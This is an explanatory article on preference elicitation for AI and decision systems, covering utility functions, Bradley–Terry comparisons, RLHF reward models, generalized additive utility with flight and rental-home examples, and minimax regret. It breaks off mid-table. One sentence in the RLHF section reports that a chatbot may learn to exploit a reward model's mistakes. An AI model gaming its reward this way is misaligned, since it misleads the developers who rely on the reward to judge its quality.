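# Asking People What They Value: The Cost and Reliability of Preference Elicitation for AI Systems

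## What it means to ask people what they want, and what it costs

Preference elicitation means finding out what people prefer by asking them questions. Economists use it to value medical treatments, shopping sites use it to recommend products, and AI developers use it to train chatbots. In each case, a person or program has to choose on other people's behalf without knowing what they would choose for themselves. Usually, they show those people two options and ask which is better.

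An outcome is one complete result that a person could prefer or not, such as a particular flight with its price, airline, departure time and number of connections. Each of those features is an attribute. A comparison is a question about which of two outcomes is better. A utility function assigns every outcome a number showing how strongly the person prefers it. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, a 2002 paper by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, uses numbers from 0 to 1. That range is a convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers are meaningful.

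A ranking from best to worst is easier to get than a utility function, and for some decisions it is enough. A traveller choosing one flight from a list, with a seat guaranteed on each, only needs to know which flight they prefer most. A ranking may not be enough when the result of a decision is uncertain. The standard rule, which Boutilier's paper adopts, is then to choose the decision with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

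Suppose a traveller ranks a nonstop flight first, a flight with one connection second, and a night in the airport last. A booking program can buy the one-connection ticket now, or join a waiting list that offers a 70% chance of the nonstop flight and a 30% chance of the night in the airport. If the nonstop flight has a utility of 1 and the night in the airport has a utility of 0, the waiting list has an expected utility of 0.7. The program should buy the ticket if the one-connection flight has a utility of 0.9 for this traveller, but join the waiting list if it has a utility of 0.4. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the program cannot decide from the ranking alone.

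Trade-offs raise the same difficulty even when no chance is involved. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two language models. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error when answering one user, while model B answers two other users with slightly better spelling and style. Model B wins two comparisons out of three. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement 0.2, model A is far better.

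Whitfill and Slocum also prove that more comparisons of this kind cannot solve the problem. Two people may agree on which answer is better for every question put to the models but disagree about which questions matter most. Their comparisons will be identical, however many they make. A training method that receives only comparisons must therefore choose the same model for both people, even though that model will be wrong for one of them.

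### The preference bottleneck

In *Elicitation of Factored Utilities*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2008) call the difficulty of getting a utility function out of a person the "preference bottleneck". They attribute it to the number of outcomes, which grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and to people's poor grasp of how strongly they prefer one outcome to another.

The number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with two possible values each make 1,024 outcomes, twenty make more than a million, and thirty make more than a billion. Ranking even 1,024 outcomes takes about 8,770 comparisons or more in general, assuming the person never makes a mistake. At half a minute per answer, that is 73 hours of work, and it produces only a ranking. Much of the research on elicitation tries to reduce this work, mainly by splitting the utility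 function into parts that involve a few attributes each.

People's uncertainty about their own strength of preference is harder to quantify. Expected utility suggests asking the traveller what chance of getting the nonstop flight from the waiting list would make them indifferent between joining the list and buying the one-connection ticket. Their answer is the utility of the one-connection flight. The logic is sound, but few travellers could say with any confidence whether their number is 0.7 or 0.8, and in the example above that difference could decide which ticket to buy.

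Such a number may also not exist. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions. For instance, the person must be able to compare any two outcomes, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models, Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions hold when people judge chatbot answers. Preferences drift as people work through a batch of questions, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular when the material is complicated. On this view, a utility function is at best an approximation, and a more precise question will not always produce a more accurate answer.

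Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence on the other side. They collected more than 25,000 judgments in which raters stated how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another. Naming a sum added roughly 6 to 10% to the time each judgment took. In a small test with pairs of models that differed on only three questions, training with these sums favoured the rater's preferred model about 90% of the time, against 83% for training with comparisons alone. So people do know something about how strong their preferences are, and money is a scale they are used to. However, the raters didn't have to pay the sums they named, so they may have exaggerated. This would do no harm if everyone exaggerated by the same proportion, since only relative sizes matter, but there is no guarantee that they do.

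Braziunas and Boutilier count mental effort, computation, money and time as costs of elicitation. The mental effort falls on the person answering. For example, a traveller comparing two flights with ten attributes each has to keep twenty facts in mind and weigh them against one another.

The system must compute which question to ask next. Boutilier's 2002 paper represents the system's uncertainty as a probability distribution over all the utility functions the person might have. To choose a good question, the system must work out how each possible answer would change that distribution and whether the change would lead to a better decision. The paper also notes that the system will still be uncertain about the utility function when the questions end. A sensible system stops asking when another answer would not improve the decision enough to justify the effort of getting it.

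Money and time are the easiest burdens to observe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a smaller contract for chatbot comparisons that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. The first weeks are spent mostly on deciding what the raters should look for, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones.

### Why close calls are expensive

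Even a careful person will not always answer a close question the same way. The standard method of allowing for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every outcome has a hidden score, and that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the gap between their scores. Write d for the score of A minus the score of B. Then:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

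When the scores are equal, d is 0, e⁻ᵈ is 1, and the probability of choosing A is one half. When A leads by 1, e⁻ᵈ is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. When A leads by only 0.2, e⁻ᵈ is about 0.82, and the probability falls to 55%. In practice, researchers work backwards, inferring the gap from how often people choose A. Adding ten points to every score would not change any of the gaps, so comparisons can reveal differences between scores but never their absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

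It takes more answers to distinguish a weak preference from no preference than a strong one. *Sample sizes required*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives a formula for this kind of problem. In its simplest form, at the usual 95% confidence level, the number of answers needed is (1.96 × 0.5 / δ)², where δ is the distance of the choice rate from 50%. This comes to about 384 answers for a choice rate of 55% (δ = 0.05) and about 18 for 73% (δ = 0.23).

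Those figures are optimistic. With 384 answers, a real 55% preference would fail to reach statistical significance about half the time. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting it needs roughly twice as many answers.

| Score gap | Choice rate (rounded) | Answers needed, simplest formula | Answers needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 1,537 | about 3,137 |
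| 0.2 | 55% | about 384 | about 783 |
| 0.5 | 62% | about 67 | about 134 |
| 1 | 73% | about 18 | about 35 |

Halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. A single answer is therefore least reliable on close calls, which also take the most answers to settle. The answers must be independent as well. A traveller who hears the same question 384 times will remember earlier replies, so the researcher needs many people or long intervals between questions. Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets of chatbot comparisons typically contain only one comparison for each pair of responses. One comparison is not enough to establish a choice rate, so a model that learns from such data has to estimate the rate from similar pairs.

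A wrong choice between two outcomes does little damage if people are nearly indifferent between them, but a choice rate near 50% doesn't always mean that they are. If half the population strongly prefers A and the other half strongly prefers B, the choice rate is also 50% and the model assigns A and B the same score, even though picking either one will leave half the population badly served.

Rates near 100% can mislead too. Whitfill and Slocum point out that almost everyone chooses an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and almost everyone chooses accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements the same large gap. It measures how consistently people choose one thing over another, which is a poor guide to how much the choice matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep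 learning, accordingly describes the model as a local approximation, useful "because it gives a simple loss", meaning a simple quantity to minimise in training.

### Four sources of error

The sample sizes above assume that people's answers vary randomly around a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research and psychology to argue that this is often untrue of the judgments used to train AI systems. Random error is one of four things that can go wrong, and the only one that collecting more answers reliably fixes. A tired rater may misread a sentence or click the wrong button, but another rater will make the opposite mistake, and over enough answers these errors cancel out.

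Disagreement between people is different, because nobody has made a mistake. One traveller cares about price and another about sleep, and a system errs if it averages their preferences into a single score that describes neither. Some apparent disagreement, however, comes from reading the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical. The system might reasonably behave differently for users with different values, but if raters have only read the word differently, someone should rewrite the instructions. Asking the same rater twice will not distinguish the two cases, because a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently.

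Answers can also depend on wording. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people choose differently depending on whether they read about a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate, although the facts are identical. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that some people chose A over B but then gave B the higher rating. Slovic later described such preferences as constructed, meaning that people form them while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. A larger sample doesn't remove the effect of wording. If a wording moves the choice rate from 50% to 60%, several thousand more answers to the same wording will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be about 60%.

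Finally, there may be no preference behind the answer. In a 1964 study of American public opinion, Philip Converse compared the answers the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the earlier answers barely predicted the later ones. People without a preference reply anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the pattern of responses dramatically. Chatbot raters may likewise have no preference when they have to score a routine greeting.

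Comparisons can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete chatbot answers is sometimes a more direct task than stating an opinion on an abstract issue, and that people probably do hold stable preferences where one answer is plainly better. They also accept that inconsistent choices can be informative, since a rater who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A that a system can defensibly learn from. They worry about questions of harm, political neutrality and other contested values, where AI systems most need guidance and people are least likely to have an answer ready.

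### How comparisons train a chatbot

AI developers use comparisons mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a rater chooses the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula to adjust the reward model so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Liu and colleagues describe a common safeguard at this stage, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, without which the chatbot may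 learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The reward model serves as a utility function, except that it pools many people's choices and nobody has to list the attributes in advance. Lambert explains that RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on problems with checkable solutions. RLHF is particularly useful for matters of style and taste that have no correct answer, such as which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better.

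## Choosing a flight: splitting a utility function into parts

A reward model works without a list of attributes, but for many decisions such a list is easy to write, and a program that has one can ask far fewer questions. Suppose a booking program describes each flight by its duration (five possible values), class (three), number of connections (three) and delay (five). These combine into 5 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 225 outcomes.

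A traveller could rank 225 outcomes in 225! ways, and each comparison can at best halve the number of rankings still possible. A complete ranking therefore takes at least log₂(225!) comparisons, or about 1,439, even if the traveller never makes a mistake. At half a minute per comparison, the ranking alone would take about twelve hours.

A full utility function has 225 values, but only 223 need to be elicited. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) explains that the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so two values can be chosen freely. Here, the best flight is set to 1 and the worst to 0.

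### One score for each attribute

The cheapest remedy is an additive utility function, which gives each attribute its own table of scores and adds them up:

u(flight) = u₁(duration) + u₂(class) + u₃(connections) + u₄(delay)

The four tables have 5 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 16 entries, but only 11 are free. The worst value in each table can have a score of 0, which leaves 12, and the scores of the best flight must add up to 1, which determines one more.

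Additive scoring is very common, and many people use it without asking whether it fits. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, observed that most procedures for rating people or products on several criteria assume, often implicitly, that the criteria are independent. In an additive function, an upgrade from economy to business class adds the same amount to every flight's score, but most travellers would pay more for a wide seat on a fourteen-hour flight than on a two-hour one.

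Suppose a traveller has the following utilities for flights that are nonstop and on time:

| | Economy | Business | Gain from business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest flight | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Longest flight | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

No additive function can reproduce this table, because an additive function would make the two gains equal. The unequal gains also affect choices between gambles. Suppose one coin toss gives either a short economy flight or a long business flight, and another gives either a short business flight or a long economy flight. Both offer a 50% chance of a short flight and a 50% chance of business class, so a traveller with additive utility would be indifferent between them. The traveller in the table has an expected utility of 0.825 for the first toss and 0.725 for the second, so they prefer the first.

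Bacchus and Grove give the same kind of example with health and wealth. Their imaginary person assigns 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being healthy but poor, 1 to being wealthy but ill, and 0 to being neither. If all four combinations are equally likely, the expected utility is 2. If the only possible outcomes are having both or having neither, each with probability one half, it rises to 2.5, although the chances of being healthy and of being wealthy are each still 50%. This person cares about the correlation between health and wealth, which an additive function cannot express.

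### Scores for small groups of attributes

Giving up on additivity need not mean going back to 223 numbers. In the flight example, class interacts with duration, because comfort matters more on a long flight. It may also interact with connections, since business passengers can wait in a lounge. Delay might be equally annoying on any flight. The utility function can then take this form:

u(flight) = u₁(delay) + u₂(duration, class) + u₃(class, connections)

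Each group of attributes with its own table is a factor, and factors may overlap, as the last two do here. A utility function can be split this way if it satisfies generalized additive independence (GAI). The three tables have 5 + 15 + 9 = 29 entries, one for each combination of values within a factor, but only 23 are free. For each of the three classes, one can move an amount from the second table to the third without changing any flight's utility, and one can do the same with a constant from the delay table to one of the others. These four shifts remove four free entries, and fixing the utilities of the best and worst flights removes two more.

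| Factors | Table entries | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All four attributes together | 225 | 223 |
| {delay}, {duration, class, connections} | 50 | 47 |
| {delay}, {duration, class}, {class, connections} | 29 | 23 |
| Each attribute alone | 16 | 11 |

The savings grow with the size of the problem. Ten attributes with five values each make almost ten million outcomes, but if the attributes interact only in a chain, each with the next, nine tables of 25 entries are enough to give every outcome a utility.

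An older compromise, called multilinear utility, gives each attribute a single set of scores and allows products of scores as well as sums. *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation* (Gonzales and Perny, 2004) shows how this can fail, using the example of a diner who likes beef least with any wine. The diner is indifferent between lamb and vegetables with white wine, but prefers lamb with red. A multilinear function has one score for lamb and one for vegetables. Because the diner is indifferent with white wine, those scores must be equal, so the diner would have to be indifferent with red wine too. A GAI function can represent these tastes because it has a separate entry for each pairing of food and wine. The paper extends the meal to include a starter and a wine that must each suit the main course, and a dessert that stands alone, which gives the same pattern of factors as the flight.

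The formal condition is about gambles, or lotteries, as economists call them. Take a lottery P over complete outcomes. Its marginal on a factor is the set of probabilities it gives to each combination of values within that factor, ignoring all the other attributes. GAI holds for a set of factors if, whenever two lotteries P and Q have the same marginal on every factor, the person is indifferent between P and Q. A theorem then states that GAI holds exactly when the utility function is a sum of one function per factor:

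u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₘ(xₘ)

Here m is the number of factors, and xᵢ is the part of outcome x that belongs to factor i. One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If utility is a sum of scores, one for each factor, then expected utility is the sum of the expected scores, and each expected score depends only on the probabilities within its own factor. Two lotteries with the same marginals therefore have the same expected utility.

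In the flight example, the condition can be tested with two coin tosses over business flights that leave on time. The first decides between a short nonstop flight and a long flight with two connections. The second decides between a short flight with two connections and a long nonstop flight. The traveller must be indifferent between the tosses, because both give the same chances for each combination of duration and class, and for each combination of class and connections. Someone who finds connections maddening on a short trip but welcomes the chance to stretch their legs on a long one would not be indifferent, so the three factors are wrong for that traveller.

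The economist Peter Fishburn introduced the condition in 1967 as "interdependent value additivity". In 1995 Bacchus and Grove, who had not seen it defined explicitly elsewhere, gave the condition its present name and derived the theorem from a later result of Fishburn's. Neither work included a questionnaire. Gonzales and Perny wrote one that works for any set of factors, and Braziunas and Boutilier (2005), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, found a way to shorten most of its questions.

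### Filling in the tables

The classical way to measure a utility is the standard gamble. The traveller states what chance of getting the best flight, and otherwise the worst, would be as attractive as getting a given flight for certain. The earlier question about the waiting list was of this kind.

The bound question is an easier version. It fixes the chance in advance, and the traveller only has to say which option they prefer. If they prefer the certain flight to a 50% gamble, the flight's utility for them is above 0.5. The next question might use 75%. Each answer halves the range of possible utilities, so after five answers it is about 0.03 wide.

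However, each halving moves the gamble closer to the point where the traveller is indifferent, which is where the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people are least reliable. An early mistake is worse still, because it removes the correct value from the range and later answers cannot restore it.

When the utility function is additive, these questions can be very short. To score premium economy, the program can ask whether the traveller would prefer premium economy for certain or a gamble between business and economy. It doesn't need to mention duration, connections or delay, because they would add the same amount to both options.

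This shortcut fails when factors overlap. Braziunas and Boutilier show why with a small example, adapted here to flights. Suppose the table for duration and class contains 10 for a short business flight and 5 for a short economy flight. We can subtract 5 from every business entry in that table and add 5 to every business entry in the table for class and connections, then do the reverse for economy. Every flight has the same total as before, but the first table now contains 5 for short business and 10 for short economy. Utility can "flow" between tables through the attribute they share, so the question of how good a short business flight is, considering only duration and class, has no definite answer.

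Gonzales and Perny give an example with four attributes in which a person always ranks three values of one attribute in the same order, whatever the other attributes are. But if we ask the person what probability would make a gamble between the best and worst values as good as the middle one, the correct answer could be 0.467, 0.505 or 0.519, depending on an attribute that the question leaves out. They conclude that a questionnaire should describe only complete outcomes. Such questions are less tiring than they sound, because the flights in a question would usually differ in only one or two attributes.

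Still, their example doesn't require so strong a conclusion, because only one of the three unstated attributes affects the answer. Braziunas and Boutilier proved that, in general, when asking about one factor, it is enough to fix the outside attributes that share a factor with an attribute in the question. They set these interfering attributes to their values in a reference outcome, an arbitrary complete outcome chosen at the start.

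The flight example shows how the proof works. Suppose the question is about duration and class. The traveller compares a long business flight for certain with a gamble that gives a short business flight with probability p and a long economy flight otherwise. If the traveller is indifferent, the utility of the certain flight equals the expected utility of the gamble. The delay score appears once on the left of that equation and twice on the right, with weights p and 1 − p. Those weights add up to one, so the score cancels and the program need not mention delay. The scores for class and connections don't cancel, because the gamble may end in economy while the certain flight is in business. The program must therefore state the number of connections and keep it the same for all three flights.

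Questions of this kind are called local questions. Braziunas and Boutilier's method relies almost entirely on them, but they can only place the entries of one table relative to each other. If a traveller rates a long business-class flight halfway between the best and worst combinations of duration and class, that answer doesn't show whether the duration and class table as a whole matters more than delay.

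To put the tables on one scale, the program asks global questions, which describe complete outcomes. For each factor, it takes the best and worst combinations of values and sets all the other attributes to their reference values. It then measures the utility of each of the two resulting flights with a standard gamble between the best and worst flights overall. This takes 2m questions for m factors, or six for the flight example, which has three factors. If the reference outcome is the worst flight overall, the worst entry in every table is that flight. Its utility is already known to be 0, so three questions are enough.

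Suppose the traveller from the earlier table goes through this procedure, using the worst flight as the reference. That flight is the longest one, in economy, with two connections and the longest delay. Some of the traveller's answers would be as follows.

| Change to the worst flight | Type of question | Chance named | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | Global | 20% | 0.20 |
| Shortest, business | Global | 60% | 0.60 |
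| Nonstop, business | Global | 50% | 0.50 |
| Business only | Local, gamble on shortest business | 50% | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Shortest only | Local, gamble on shortest business | 83% | 0.83 × 0.60 ≈ 0.50 |
| Nonstop only | Local, gamble on nonstop business | 50% | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 |

The program can now calculate the utility of flights the traveller has never considered. For a short, nonstop business flight with the longest delay, it adds 0.60 for the shortest business flight and 0.50 for the nonstop business flight. This counts the upgrade to business twice, so it subtracts 0.30, which leaves 0.80. Removing the delay adds 0.20, which brings the total to 1, the utility of the best flight. Fishburn's general formula also adds the utilities for the factors, subtracts what overlapping factors have in common, and corrects again where three or more overlap.

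The stated number of connections affects the answers. With two connections, this traveller answers 50% for the long business flight. With nonstop flights, the answer would be about 45%. If a program left connections out of the question, it could not determine which case the answer applied to.

The procedure collects 23 local answers and three global ones to determine 23 free numbers, which leaves three extra answers for checking consistency. The tables for {duration, class} and {class, connections} both contain the reference flight upgraded to business and the reference flight upgraded to premium economy, so the program measures each of these twice. The utility of the best flight must also come to 1. If the numbers disagree by more than a little, either the traveller has made a mistake or the factors are wrong.

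At five bound questions per number, the GAI version takes 130 answers, or a little over an hour at half a minute each. That is about twice the 60 answers the additive version takes. Measuring every flight separately would take 1,115 answers, about eight times as many as the GAI version, and more than nine hours of gambles between complete flights. These figures assume that nobody makes mistakes, and gambles probably take longer to consider than plain comparisons.

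Local questions can also be long. *Preference Elicitation and Generalized Additive Utility* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2006), a summary of their work, acknowledges that GAI comes "at the cost of much more complex elicitation". In an example from the 2005 paper with seven attributes and five factors, a question about one of the two-attribute factors has to fix two other attributes. A question about the largest factor, which has four attributes, has to fix the remaining three, so it describes a complete outcome. The person has to keep the fixed attributes in mind but doesn't have to trade them against anything, so the question is still easier than comparing two unrelated outcomes. Local questions save the most effort when each attribute belongs to few factors.

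### Who chooses the factors?

All of this assumes that someone already knows the factors. Bacchus and Grove thought it "probably unreasonable" to try to discover a GAI condition directly, because it is a single statement about all the factors at once. They proposed testing attributes in pairs instead, to see whether the person cares about the correlation between the two when everything else stays the same. The analyst draws a dot for each attribute and joins two dots with a line if the person does care. In the flight example, lines would join duration to class and class to connections, and delay would have no lines.

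Bacchus and Grove proved that such a drawing shows the factors. Each factor is a set of dots that all have lines to each other, with no other dot that has lines to all of them. For the flight, the factors are {delay}, {duration, class} and {class, connections}.

The method can miss some structure. If duration also interacts with connections, the three dots form a triangle, and the drawing gives one factor containing all three attributes, which needs 45 entries. But the drawing would be the same if the attributes interacted only in pairs. In that case, three tables with 39 entries in total would be enough, and the whole utility function would have 31 free numbers instead of 47. Gonzales and Perny's procedure has a similar drawback. It works best when the factors form a tree, so they merge factors to remove any loops. They also consider it unreasonable in practice to elicit a table for more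 than three attributes.

Testing properly whether even one pair of attributes interacts takes many questions. In each test for duration and class, the traveller compares two coin tosses like those above, made from two durations and two classes. The tests need to cover all five durations and three classes at each of the 15 combinations of connections and delay. Without further assumptions, it takes 120 tests to establish that the two attributes don't interact, while one clear preference is enough to show that they do. Independence is much harder to confirm because a test supports it only when the traveller is indifferent. Telling indifference from a weak preference can take hundreds of independent answers, more than any traveller will give about one pair of coin tosses.

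In practice, then, an analyst usually relies on judgment. Bacchus and Grove, writing about a related form of independence, remark that such judgments are about relevance, which people seem to be good at judging. They offer no evidence for this, and the analyst's sense of what is relevant may not match the traveller's. Braziunas and Boutilier, whose algorithm takes the factors as given, say that methods for finding them are of primary importance for future work.

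A wrong choice of factors can cause errors that go unnoticed. Suppose a program assumes additive utility for the traveller above and measures each attribute separately, starting from the worst flight. It finds that the shortest duration adds 0.50, business class 0.30, a nonstop route 0.25 and punctuality 0.20. All four answers are correct, but they add up to 1.25, and the total for the best flight should be 1. Many scoring procedures rescale the weights to add up to 1, which here gives 0.40, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.16.

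The traveller then needs a short nonstop flight, and the program has to choose between economy on time and business with the longest delay. It calculates 0.76 for economy and 0.84 for business, so it books the delayed flight. The traveller's actual utilities are 0.95 for economy and 0.80 for business. The program chose wrongly because it measured the value of business class on a long flight and applied it to a short one. Asking the same questions again would only increase its confidence in the same booking. The excess of 0.25 was a sign of this problem, but the rescaling removed it. A GAI function can lead to the same kind of error if its factors leave out an interaction that matters, or if the list leaves out a whole attribute, such as price, which the flight example doesn't include.

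### Renting a car, planning a week, furnishing a hotel

Four attributes are easy to handle. Braziunas and Boutilier's 2005 paper tests the method on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes, each with two to nine values, which makes almost 62 billion possible cars. Splitting the utility function into 13 factors, each with at most five attributes, reduces it to 378 numbers. The researchers simulated customers by drawing utility functions at random and had a program answer bound questions for them. When the system chose each question for its expected effect on the final decision, 50 questions cut the error in its recommendations by at least half. Even 100 random questions cut it by at most 20%.

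So a good recommendation may need far fewer answers than there are numbers in the tables. But the test left out most of what makes elicitation difficult. The simulated customers never made mistakes, the factors were correct by construction, and the researchers assumed that the program already had the utilities that global questions are meant to provide. Obtaining those utilities for 13 factors could take 26 standard gambles between cars described by 26 attributes each. The program also never asked a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one, which is efficient with perfect customers but would leave real customers' mistakes undetected.

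Dragone, Kumar and colleagues (2017) make several of these criticisms in *Decomposition Strategies for Constructive Preference Elicitation*, which studies problems where a program assembles a new product, such as a travel plan, from many components. They argue that methods like Gonzales and Perny's become infeasible in such problems because they try to measure the whole utility function and ask people to compare complete outcomes. Later methods ask local questions but still need complete outcomes for calibration. The versions that guard against the worst case also require people never to contradict themselves, which Dragone and colleagues consider unrealistic for anyone but an expert. They cite an experiment in which some people showed signs of overload when solving logic puzzles with only three variables and at most eight conditions.

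They also object that the versions based on probabilities, such as the one in the car-rental test, are too slow even for small problems of this kind. The evidence on speed is mixed, since Braziunas and Boutilier's program took only about a second to choose each question, with billions of possible cars. The objection about calibration is harder to answer. Answering six global questions about flights with four attributes is a minor nuisance, but the burden grows with the number of factors and the length of each description.

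Dragone and colleagues' own method doesn't need calibration. In one of their tests, the program plans a week of training for an athlete, with five time slots a day. It shows the athlete one day of the plan, along with whatever the athlete needs to know about the neighbouring days, and the athlete improves that day. The program then gives more weight to the features the change increased and less to those it reduced, and moves on to another day. Since the athlete always edits a real plan, the program never has to ask the athlete how much one day matters compared with another. A careless edit shifts the weights slightly the wrong way, but later edits can correct this.

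With simulated athletes, the plans came close to the best possible within about 50 edits. In a harder test, which involved furnishing 15 hotel rooms, the shortfall from the best design fell to about a tenth of its initial size in around 100 edits. Each edit takes more work than a yes or no answer, because the person has to come up with an improvement. The program also learned more slowly when the simulated athletes made only a tenth of the possible improvement each time than when they made a third or a half.

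The method can also get stuck. Dragone and colleagues show only that it approaches a local optimum, a plan that no change to a single part would improve. A hotel might be better if a suite and a dormitory swapped places, even though changing either room alone would make it worse. A person who sees one room at a time can't propose the swap. When parts share features, the method sometimes updates only the features assigned to the part on display. Their bound on its average shortfall therefore includes a term for the skipped features, which may not disappear with more edits.

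## Recommending a rented home: stopping before every question is asked

A few answers from a student looking for a place to rent may be enough to find the best home on offer, or one close to it, without working out a utility for every home that could exist. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) gives two reasons. Preferences among homes that aren't available have no direct bearing on the choice, and if one home is certainly worse than another, it doesn't matter how much worse.

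Braziunas and Boutilier (2010), in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, tested this idea on 40 people. UTPREF helps students search for rental accommodation. It keeps a GAI utility function for each user, with many of its numbers still uncertain, and recommends a home using the minimax regret rule. Braziunas and Boutilier examined whether the system found good homes, whether people understood and accepted the rule, and whether questions that strictly follow GAI theory gave more accurate results.

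### Two rules for choosing under uncertainty

In their 2008 article on the preference bottleneck, Braziunas and Boutilier use three flights to illustrate minimax regret and its main rival. The program has narrowed the traveller's utility function to two candidates, u₁ and u₂, which assign a dollar value to each flight.

| Flight | Value under u₁ | Value under u₂ | Expected utility | Largest regret |
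|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 350 | 380 | 300 |
| B | 200 | 650 | 380 | 200 |
| C | 300 | 600 | 420 | 100 |

Suppose the program gives u₁ a probability of 60% and u₂ a probability of 40%. The expected utility of flight C is then 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 600 = 420, the highest of the three. Flight C isn't the traveller's favourite under either function, but it is a good compromise.

The program could also ask a question before choosing. The expected value of information is how much the question is expected to improve the final decision. A question that revealed the correct function for certain would let the program choose A under u₁ and B under u₂. The expected utility would then be 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 650 = 500, which is 80 dollars more than without the question.

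Now suppose the answer points to the correct function only 85% of the time. An answer that points to u₁ raises the probability of u₁ from 60% to about 89%, and the program chooses A. An answer that points to u₂ raises the probability of u₂ from 40% to about 79%, and the program chooses B. The expected utility averaged over both answers is 464, so the question is worth asking if the traveller values the time and effort of answering it at less than 44 dollars.

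At an accuracy of 62%, the same question doesn't help, because C would still be the best choice after either answer, even though the probabilities would shift. A question that reduces uncertainty is therefore not always useful. In *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) argue that judging questions by their effect on the decision can often produce better questions than judging them by how much they reduce uncertainty. The same principle applies to choosing comparisons for training language models.

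However, a program that looks only one question ahead can stop too soon. If it asks two independent questions that are each 62% accurate, and both answers point to u₁, the probability of u₁ rises to 80% and A becomes a better recommendation than C. Together the questions are worth almost nine dollars, although the first is worth nothing alone. Planning several questions ahead avoids this mistake but takes much more computation. Viappiani and Boutilier note that, except in simple cases, even finding the single most valuable question is infeasible during a conversation, so systems usually rely on shortcuts.

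Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, and it doesn't need probabilities. The regret of an option is how far it falls short of the best one available. Under u₁ the best flight is A, so choosing C loses 100 dollars. Under u₂ the best flight is B, and choosing C loses 50 dollars. The largest regret for C is therefore 100, compared with 300 for A and 200 for B, so minimax regret again selects C.

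This rule is less pessimistic than maximising the worst possible value. A program that did that would choose flight A, which is worth at least 350 dollars, even though the traveller might value B at 300 dollars more. *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features* (Boutilier, 2009) gives a more extreme example with three options and three possible utility functions. The first option scores 8, 2 and 1, the second scores 7, 7 and 1, and the third scores 2 every time. Maximising the worst value selects the third. Minimax regret selects the second, which is never more than 1 below the best score.

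But ignoring probabilities can lead to a worse choice. If the program were 95% sure of u₁, expected utility would favour A by a wide margin, while minimax regret would still choose C and probably cost the traveller 100 dollars. The rule makes most sense when the program has no trustworthy probabilities, for example when it knows nothing about a new user. Boutilier adds that minimax regret can be easier to compute.

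### Four homes and two questions

A real program starts with far more than two candidate functions. Suppose a student is choosing among four homes. Living near campus is worth x dollars a month to them, and a private bathroom is worth y. The program has only a range for each number, from 0 to 400.

| Home | Near campus | Private bathroom | Monthly rent | Value compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
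| A | No | No | $800 | 0 |
| B | Yes | No | $1,000 | x − 200 |
| C | No | Yes | $950 | y − 150 |
| D | Yes | Yes | $1,200 | x + y − 400 |

Every pair of values for x and y is a possible utility function, so the candidates form a square with sides of 400. Without asking anything, the program would recommend C, but the student could lose up to $350 a month. The loss would be that large if x were 400 and y were 0, which would make B the best home.

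The program can choose a question using what Boutilier and colleagues call the current solution strategy. It looks at the uncertain numbers that affect the value of two homes: C, which it would recommend now, and B, the home the user could most regret not getting if the program recommended C. It picks the number with the widest range and asks whether that number is above the midpoint of its range. Here x and y have equally wide ranges, so the program may start with either.

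It asks whether living near campus is worth more than $200 a month. The student says no, which removes half of the square. It then asks whether a private bathroom is worth more than $200 a month. The student says yes, and a quarter of the square is left.

| Home | Largest regret at the start | After the first answer | After the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
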